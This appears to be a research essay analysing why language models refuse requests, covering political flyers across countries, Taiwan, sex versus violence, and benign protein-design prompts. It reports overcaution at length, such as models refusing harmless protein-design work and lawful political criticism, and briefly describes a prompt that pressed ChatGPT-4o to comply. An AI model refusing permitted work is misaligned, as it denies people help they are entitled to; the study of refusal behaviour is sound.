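| GPT-5.2 refuses equally for both groups of jurisdictions | No | Yes, if the rule covers all political material | No |
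| Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick refuse almost only for restrictive countries | Yes | Only if the rule follows local law | Yes |
| Refusals of opinions don't depend on the country | No | Yes | Yes, since an opinion exposes the user to less danger |
| US-developed models refuse to help organise in China but will write about it | Partly | Not under any known rule | Yes |
| Both models write flyers against Erdoğan | Unclear | Only without a local-law rule | No |
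| Claude refuses more for Taiwan than for other permissive places | Only as a loose association | Not under any known rule | No |

Developer rules are the best explanation for the Chinese models' refusals. Chinese law requires political restrictions, the regulator checks for them, and models made elsewhere refuse much less, even in Chinese. But none of the studies tested a Chinese base model, so they cannot show how much of the tendency to refuse existed before post-training.

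The American models are harder to explain. The Board notes that all six companies whose models it tested tell users not to break local laws. A model that applied this condition to the place it was writing about might refuse a flyer that would be illegal there. But the condition applies to users, and a developer that wanted its models to enforce Thai law abroad would presumably want them to enforce Turkish law too. Meta declined to comment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond (Osmonbekov 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*).

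Models could also have learned from the web that criticism of certain rulers is forbidden, without any developer intending it. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned criminal penalties and lèse-majesté in its reasoning for almost all requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. It probably learned about those laws partly from journalism and encyclopedias, many of which criticise them. If so, the model may have learned to follow a prohibition from reports about it. The Board suggests that weak associations from training text could explain some of the differences between jurisdictions, and that post-training more likely explains the more consistent ones.

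If models absorb a tendency to refuse from web text, those trained on similar text should show it similarly. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro come from the same company and probably learned from much of the same web text, yet Flash refused nothing and Pro refused 30% of requests about restrictive countries. At the least, post-training or some other choice by Google determined whether the tendency appeared.

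Concern for the user fits the American models' behaviour better in several respects. Nearly all the models refused protest flyers more often than limericks, and a flyer is more likely to draw police attention to its author. Llama 4 Maverick cautiously advised users neither to support repressive governments nor to protest against them. The US-developed models in Liu and colleagues' study mostly refused the most dangerous combination, organising against the Chinese government in China. Organising a strike is considerably riskier in Wuhan than in Marseille, although Liu and colleagues treat the matched requests as equivalent apart from the political setting.

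This explanation also weakens the Board's claim that models are extending censorship to users in free countries. The test computer was in Australia, but the prompts didn't mention this. The flyer request began by describing a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably assume that the user was there. The Board gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want to criticise China, but it didn't test a prompt about them. If models refused to write a flyer for a lawful demonstration in Brisbane, danger to the user would be a poor explanation for the refusal.

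Even where the danger is real, refusal is a crude way to protect someone. A dissident in Bangkok probably understands Thailand's laws better than the model does and has decided to protest anyway. To make that person safer, the model could write the flyer and suggest leaving names off it. The refusals also don't consistently match the danger. Llama 4 Maverick refused only one of five requests for a flyer against Mohammed bin Salman but all five against Cambodia's king, although Saudi Arabia punishes dissent very harshly. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the wording of a single prompt may partly explain it.

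The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want*, an article about the study, suggests that inadequate checks by developers could explain many of the effects, rather than deliberate censorship. This fits the American results reasonably well. A company may train a model to avoid political trouble, or to protect people from harm, without testing whether it then shields some rulers from criticism more than others.

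### Taiwan

None of the three readings easily explains the results for Taiwan. Taiwan protects political speech, and a flyer against its president, Lai Ching-te, would not normally put anyone in danger. Yet the ten models refused 23.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with about 11% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. One of the five restrictive countries had a lower refusal rate than Taiwan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive jurisdictions. For Claude Opus 4.1, the rates were 82.5% and 47.5%.

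The Oversight Board's figures for individual models appear to contain an error. According to the text, Gemini 3 Flash never refused to produce critical material, but the table for Taiwan lists its refusal rate as 25%. Several labels in that table are probably in the wrong order. If the rows are relabeled alphabetically, the averages across Taiwan and the other four jurisdictions match the rates in the text for every model that can be checked. With that correction, the 25% belongs to DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 3 Flash's rate is zero, and Claude's figures stay the same.

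A model that had absorbed Beijing's censorship should write the flyer readily, because China's government objects to support for Taiwanese independence, not to criticism of Lai. A model following a Chinese developer's rules should do the same, though DeepSeek-V3 may have refused because the phrase "president of Taiwan" treats the island as a country. Anthropic has no known reason to avoid that phrase.

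A looser association fits better. Much writing about Taiwan concerns China, censorship and the risk of war, and a model could learn from it that the whole subject is sensitive without learning who objects to what. The Claude models would then be responding to the topic rather than the criticism. Post-training could produce the same result if it taught them to stay neutral in territorial disputes, or to be cautious with material that might serve a foreign influence campaign. Asking for flyers in favour of Lai's government would help distinguish these explanations. A model that avoids the topic should refuse those too, whereas one that only avoids helping Beijing should write them.

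## Does moderation history predict what is refused too often or too rarely?

The inheritance claim covers all subjects, and political criticism is only one of them. A wider test would score many kinds of request on their history of restriction and on how harmful they are, before anyone looks at refusal rates, and then check which score predicts the refusals.

### A forecast that can fail

The test fits one equation to the refusal rates:

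refusal = a + b·H + c·R

H is the harm that fulfilling a typical request would do, R is how strictly law, ratings boards, platforms and payment firms have limited such content, and a is a constant. The coefficient b is the rise in refusals for each extra point of harm when restriction stays the same, and c is the rise for each extra point of restriction when harm stays the same. If refusals depended only on harm, c would be zero. If they inherit the web's history of restriction, c should be above zero, with over-refusal where R exceeds H and under-refusal where H exceeds R.

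All the numbers in this example are invented. The scores run from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

| Request | H | R | Refusal rate | Rate from the fitted equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | 1 | 1 | 0% | −3% |
| Love scene between adults | 1 | 3 | 40% | 47% |
| Insulting message to a colleague | 2 | 2 | 50% | 42% |
| Letter pressing a relative to change a will | 3 | 1 | 30% | 37% |
| Bomb instructions | 3 | 3 | 90% | 87% |

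The best-fitting equation is refusal = −48 + 20H + 25R, in percentage points. (A real analysis would use a curve that cannot fall below zero.) The love scene and the recipe have the same harm score, but their predicted refusal rates differ by 50 points because their R scores differ. The equation fits these rates closely, but with only five categories, the 95% confidence interval for c, the coefficient on R, runs from about 5 to 45.

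Adding categories helps most if they are heavily restricted but not very harmful, or harmful but lightly restricted. Much of what platforms restrict heavily is also harmful. If the restriction and harm scores have a correlation of 0.9, the margin of error on c is about 2.3 times as wide as if they were uncorrelated.

The harm scores can also mislead. The people who score harm grew up with the same age ratings and taboos, which may bias their scores, and the scores will also be imprecise. R tends to be high where true harm is high, so it will pick up some of the effect of harm that imprecise scores miss. The estimate of c could then be above zero even for a model whose refusals depended only on harm.

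### Other causes of a positive c

If refusals came from developer rules, c would also be above zero. One aim of the October 2025 Model Spec is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm, which also motivated many platform rules. Adding a term for each company's written rules wouldn't separate the two explanations, because those rules may have been copied from platform rules.

Comparing companies is more useful. If models absorbed their norms from similar web text, c should be similar across companies, but it could vary widely if the norms came from company rules. A positive c in a base model whose training text predates ChatGPT would be even better evidence that the norms came from web text.

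A positive c could also arise because some harms are hard to recognise. Moderators rarely restricted manipulation in private messages partly because they couldn't see it, and a model may write the letter about the will because it classifies the request as just a family matter. R and the refusal rate would then both be low without one causing the other. To check this, researchers could ask the model separately whether the letter is harmful. If the model labels the letter harmful but still writes it, failure to recognise the harm doesn't explain why it complied.

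### Sex against violence

Ratings boards and platforms have been stricter about sex between adults than about fictional violence, so the forecast is that models will be too.

In *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o*, Balestri (2024) asked the OpenAI model how to perform various acts, 30 times each. It gave a relevant answer to about 37% of the sexual requests and 68% of those about violence or drugs. It answered every request about making methamphetamine and 43% of those about making a bomb, but only 20 to 33% of those about oral sex. In a test with images, it added dead people to a picture of a nuclear disaster on the first attempt, but never added a half-naked man or woman in ten attempts.

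These refusal rates came from an unusual prompt, which told the model that it always fulfils requests, dictated its opening words and asked for five steps of two sentences each. Balestri counted relevant answers without checking whether they were dangerous, and ten sentences on making a drug may contain little usable information. The comparison also uses only nine sexual phrases and seven others. Balestri's significance test treats every attempt as independent and gives p < 0.0001. Comparing the averages for the phrases instead gives a p of about 0.09, so the gap could be partly due to the choice of phrases.

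The difference between men and women was larger. The model answered 26 of 30 requests about licking a male nipple and 2 of 30 about a female one, which resembles platform rules such as Tumblr's ban on "female-presenting nipples". But it answered 24 of 30 requests about killing a man and none about killing a woman, and platforms have no history of allowing one and forbidding the other. It also refused every request about killing a person of a named race. The model may have treated any mention of a group that hate-speech rules protect as a warning sign. If so, the nipple result need not come from rules on nudity.

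Balestri suggests that the training data was influenced by media that accept violence more readily than sex, but mainly blames companies' fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. The experiment varied only the requests, so it tests neither cause.

Every television episode has an age rating, which can serve as a measure of restriction. In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) took plot summaries of 1,392 episodes from the first seasons of 100 popular shows and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write scripts from them. They ran these through OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flagged 18.6% of GPT-3.5's scripts and 17.2% of GPT-4's. It also flagged 69% of 81 real scripts, including half of those rated TV-PG, which carries only a warning about younger children. The real scripts averaged about 20 times the length of the generated ones, so they contained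 far more text that could be flagged.

Their regression is the closest published equivalent of the test for c. After allowing for genre, each step up in age rating raised the chance that the classifier would flag a GPT-3.5 script by 4.4 percentage points (p = 0.008). Genre mattered more, with horror adding 22 points and crime 17, though romance added nothing. But the regression doesn't control for harm, and age ratings partly reflect what happens in the episode, so the 4.4 points can't be read as an effect of restriction history.

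Violence was the main reason for flags, the opposite of the forecast. The model's own writing fits the forecast better. Real scripts scored high for sexual content, generated scripts scored much lower, and GPT-4 sometimes declined the task because the material might be explicit. Mahomed and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had tuned the models to avoid sex. If so, the models left sex out of the scripts before the classifier was applied, but still wrote fights that it flagged. A regression should therefore treat a model's refusals and a classifier's flags as separate outcomes.

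*There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues) compares more subjects, though violence isn't one of its categories. The researchers put sensitive statements and questions to 15 models in 13 languages and collected over 700,000 responses. They counted as restrictions both flat refusals and "soft moderation", such as evasion, heavy disclaimers or false information. The models restricted 70% of their answers in a miscellaneous group that included bomb-making, 53% on hate speech, 42% on sexual content, 17% on politics and 13% on religion.

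These five rates allow a rough version of the regression. Suppose the harm score H is 3 for the miscellaneous group, 2 for hate and 1 for the rest, and the restriction score R is 3 for the miscellaneous group, hate and sex and 1 for politics and religion. Then b is about 14 points and c about 13, so harm and restriction matter about equally. But several of the 12 countries in the study censor politics heavily, and raising R for politics to 3 cuts c to about 9 and raises b to about 20. This is only an illustration, because the scores were chosen after seeing the rates, which makes it possible to pick scores that produce a preferred result.

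Models flatly refused 21.8% of the sexual prompts but only 8.5% of the hate speech, although hate speech plausibly does more harm than most sexual content between adults. Part of the difference may come from the form of the prompts. Many of the hate prompts were statements of opinion, such as one declaring hatred of Jews. A model can object to such a statement, but there is no task to refuse, as there is when a user asks where to find prostitutes in Cuba.

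The figures for soft moderation are less reliable than those for flat refusals. The researchers trained a classifier to detect soft moderation, using answers to unsafe prompts as examples of it and answers to safe prompts as examples of its absence. The classifier could therefore have learned to recognise unsafe subjects as well as evasive answers. It found soft moderation in 54% of responses, while two general-purpose models found it in about 16%. However, human checkers agreed with the classifier in 91% of the cases they examined.

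Restriction rates also differed by company. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku restricted its answers to the German prompts on sexuality almost twice as often as xAI's Grok 2 did. A norm that both models learned from the same web doesn't explain that gap.

### Where the rules on erotica stand

The models in these three studies date from 2023 to spring 2025, and OpenAI has revised its rules since it released most of these models. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the February 2025 Model Spec puts gore in the same "sensitive" tier as erotica. If a model trained under that version still refused love scenes more often than gory ones, the wording of the rule would not explain the difference.

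In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. He defended the decision by saying the company was not the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, postponed it to early 2026, and in March shelved it indefinitely. In September Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date and that the existing limits on erotic content applied.

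xAI has taken a more permissive line. TechSpot contrasts ChatGPT with Grok, which has a "Spicy mode" and looser restrictions. OpenAI has meanwhile tightened its rules for teenagers. On 18 August 2026 it began to introduce a stricter version of ChatGPT and to enrol young users automatically, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*.

Some of OpenAI's reasons for shelving adult mode concerned harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the *Financial Times*, says that the company's age-estimation software misclassified about one user in ten. Advisers also feared that sexual conversations would lead users into unhealthy emotional attachments. These are serious objections to a chatbot that plays a lover, but they apply much less to helping someone write a love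 scene for a novel.

Some investors objected for a different reason, asking why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". Advertisers and payment firms had put similar pressure on platforms. But OpenAI's investors were protecting their own money in 2026, and would have had the same reason to object if no platform had ever banned anything. Erotica could therefore have a high refusal rate and a high R because the same commercial pressure recurred, even if AI refusals inherited nothing from earlier moderation.

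### Harms that moderators rarely listed

The other prediction is that models help too readily with serious harms that moderators rarely dealt with. For example, an employer might ask for a notice telling staff that the half hour they spend setting up doesn't count as paid work. Someone might ask for household rules requiring a partner to hand over their wages and share their location at all times. A seller might ask for a description of a damaged car that misleads the buyer even though every sentence is accurate.

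These studies can't show how often models refuse such requests. The classifier in the television audit had 11 categories, all types of hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content or violence. Lipphardt and colleagues had no separate category for fraud, wage theft or coercive control (one partner's domination of the other's daily life). The BELLS-O evaluation covers harmful manipulation, but it doesn't measure the models' own refusals.

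Building a test from moderation categories hides this kind of under-refusal. In another invented example, users make 1,000 harmful requests. The model refuses 95% of the 700 that fall into categories platforms moderate and 40% of the 300 that don't, so its overall refusal rate is 78.5%. Suppose researchers select test prompts with a moderation classifier that keeps 90% of the 700 but only 10% of the 300. The test then contains 660 prompts, and the model refuses 92.5% of them. The test includes only 18 of the model's 180 failures on unmoderated harms.

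If the researchers also use a moderation classifier to score the answers, it may pass some of the remaining 18, because a polite letter to an aunt contains nothing the classifier was trained to flag. Such a test can't estimate c well either, because almost all its harmful prompts have a high R, which leaves few low-R prompts to compare them with.

A better test would use requests based on records of harm, such as court cases about contested wills, labour inspectors' findings on unpaid wages, and fraud complaints. Researchers could ask people who work on such cases to score the harm. Each request would also need a similar but harmless version to test for over-refusal. For example, a model would be over-refusing if it wouldn't help a husband and wife share their locations when both want to.

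### Needless refusals without a moderation history

Protein design has almost no history of content moderation, since platforms and ratings boards have had little reason to consider it. If a history of restriction were the main cause of over-refusal, models should rarely refuse harmless requests about protein design.

RefusalBench, the set of 141 matched prompts by Weidener and colleagues, shows that some models often refuse even the benign versions, which concern human proteins. Across 18 of the 19 models, the refusal rate was 20% for the benign prompts, 34% for the borderline ones and 42% for the dual-use ones. The average hides very different models:

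| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's four models as for the others. The 95% confidence interval, adjusted for the small number of models, is 5.7 to 78. Because Anthropic may screen requests with separate software, the figure describes its service as a whole and not what its models learned.

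Weidener and colleagues also ranked eight types of task in advance by how directly someone could act on the answer. The rates at which Anthropic's models refused benign requests followed that ranking closely (rank correlation 0.98), from 10% for predicting a protein's structure to 84% for designing an enzyme and 100% for making a protein more stable, although only three tasks were of that last type. In the borderline versions, the models refused 35% of requests to write data-analysis scripts and every request of the other seven types. This pattern is more likely to come from a company worrying about what people could do with an answer, even if it refused much too broadly, than from a taboo on the whole subject.

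A further 15 requests were openly harmful, and Weidener and colleagues expected any well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of them. They sent each request to every model five times. Seven models, including all four of Anthropic's, refused all 75 attempts. Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one attempt. Those three models' results fit the forecast that models under-refuse harms with little moderation history, but the other seven models' results contradict it. The model's developer seems to matter far more than the subject's moderation history.

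A supporter of the inheritance claim could reply that biology does have a restriction history, in laws on dangerous organisms and rules for laboratories. Weidener and colleagues used official lists of this kind to sort their prompts. Counting this history would raise R for the dual-use prompts and perhaps explain why some models refuse them, but the human proteins in the benign prompts aren't on those lists.

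A better objection to the harm score is that a developer may think a given request is very unlikely to contribute to an epidemic, but still refuse it because an epidemic would be so terrible. H would then be higher for biology than the harmlessness of a typical request suggests, and some apparent over-refusals would reflect caution about harm. Weidener and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether such strict filters prevent meaningful help to attackers or mostly obstruct legitimate research. However, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both refused every dual-use request, while Opus 4.6 refused only 33% of the benign ones and Opus 4.7 refused 77%.

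Cybersecurity probably resembles biology, because Anthropic accepts that its cybersecurity filters will block some harmless work. But platforms did have some rules against hacking, and RefusalBench doesn't cover cybersecurity.

### Do refusals lag behind a change in the rules?

The timing of changes in refusals could help separate the explanations. If platforms relax a rule while the harm stays the same, a model that judges harm should keep refusing as before. A developer that copied the rule could change its models within weeks, if it chose to follow the platforms. A norm absorbed from web text should fade slowly, and only in newly pretrained models, because the old text stays on the web. For example, if a corpus has nine years' worth of text from before the change and gains one more year's worth annually, the newer text makes up 10% of it after one year and 25% after three.

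Few reversals of moderation policy would make a clean test. Facebook changed its policy on claims about the origin of Covid-19 before ChatGPT was released, and views of the evidence were changing at the same time. Meta loosened its rules on insults in January 2025, but people dispute how harmful that speech is. YouTube's decision in July 2025 to stop penalising swearing early in a video is more suitable, because the harm of swearing had not changed.

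Researchers would ask successive versions of several models for comic dialogue with strong language, and also for something harmless whose rules had stayed the same. Subtracting the change on the comparison subject would remove the general decline in over-refusal:

effect = (change in refusals on swearing) − (change in refusals on the comparison subject)

They would need model versions from before and after July 2025. Models with public weights are the safest choice, since a company can withdraw or quietly update the others.

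Dai and colleagues showed that such monitoring is practical by building a system called AI Watchman. However, the sudden changes they found with it didn't follow any announced reversal by a platform.

The closest evidence on lag comes from OpenAI's attempt at adult mode. According to The Next Web, engineers found it harder than expected to make models produce explicit material reliably after building them to avoid it. When the engineers trained them on sexual text, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality, which was hard to filter out. *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No. Stop Sterilizing Art*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, complains that ChatGPT said it would never allow explicit content, despite Altman's announcement. That is one anecdote, and a model's account of its own policy is unreliable.

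The engineers' difficulty suggests that a model can keep refusing after the decision behind the refusals has changed. But that decision was OpenAI's own, so even a long lag between a platform lifting a restriction and a model ceasing to follow it would not show that the model had learned the restriction in pretraining. To show that, researchers would have to find the same lag in base models.

### The forecasts against the evidence

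| Forecast from restriction history | Finding | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models refuse sex more than violence | ChatGPT-4o answered 37% of sexual requests and 68% of those about violence or drugs | Weak to moderate: one old model, 16 phrases, prompts that pressed it to comply |
| Classifiers flag sex more than violence | Violence dominated the flags on television scripts | Moderate evidence against, for one company's classifier |
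| Restriction still matters at equal harm (c above zero) | Flags rose 4.4 points with each step in age rating | Weak: no measure of harm |
| Models refuse sexual content more than its harm warrants | Flat refusals of 21.8%, against 8.5% for hate speech | Moderate for the gap, weak for its cause |
| Models trained on similar text refuse similar things | Refusals of benign protein-design requests ranged from 0% to 91.5% | Strong evidence that companies' choices matter more in biology |
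| Models rarely over-refuse subjects with little moderation history | Across 18 models, the refusal rate for benign protein-design requests was 20% | Strong evidence against restriction history as the only cause |
| Models help too readily with harms that moderators rarely listed | These studies have no separate categories for wage theft, coercive control or subtle fraud | No evidence either way |
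| Refusals lag after platforms reverse a rule | OpenAI found it hard to retrain models that it had built to avoid sex | Very weak: indirect, and about a developer's own rule |
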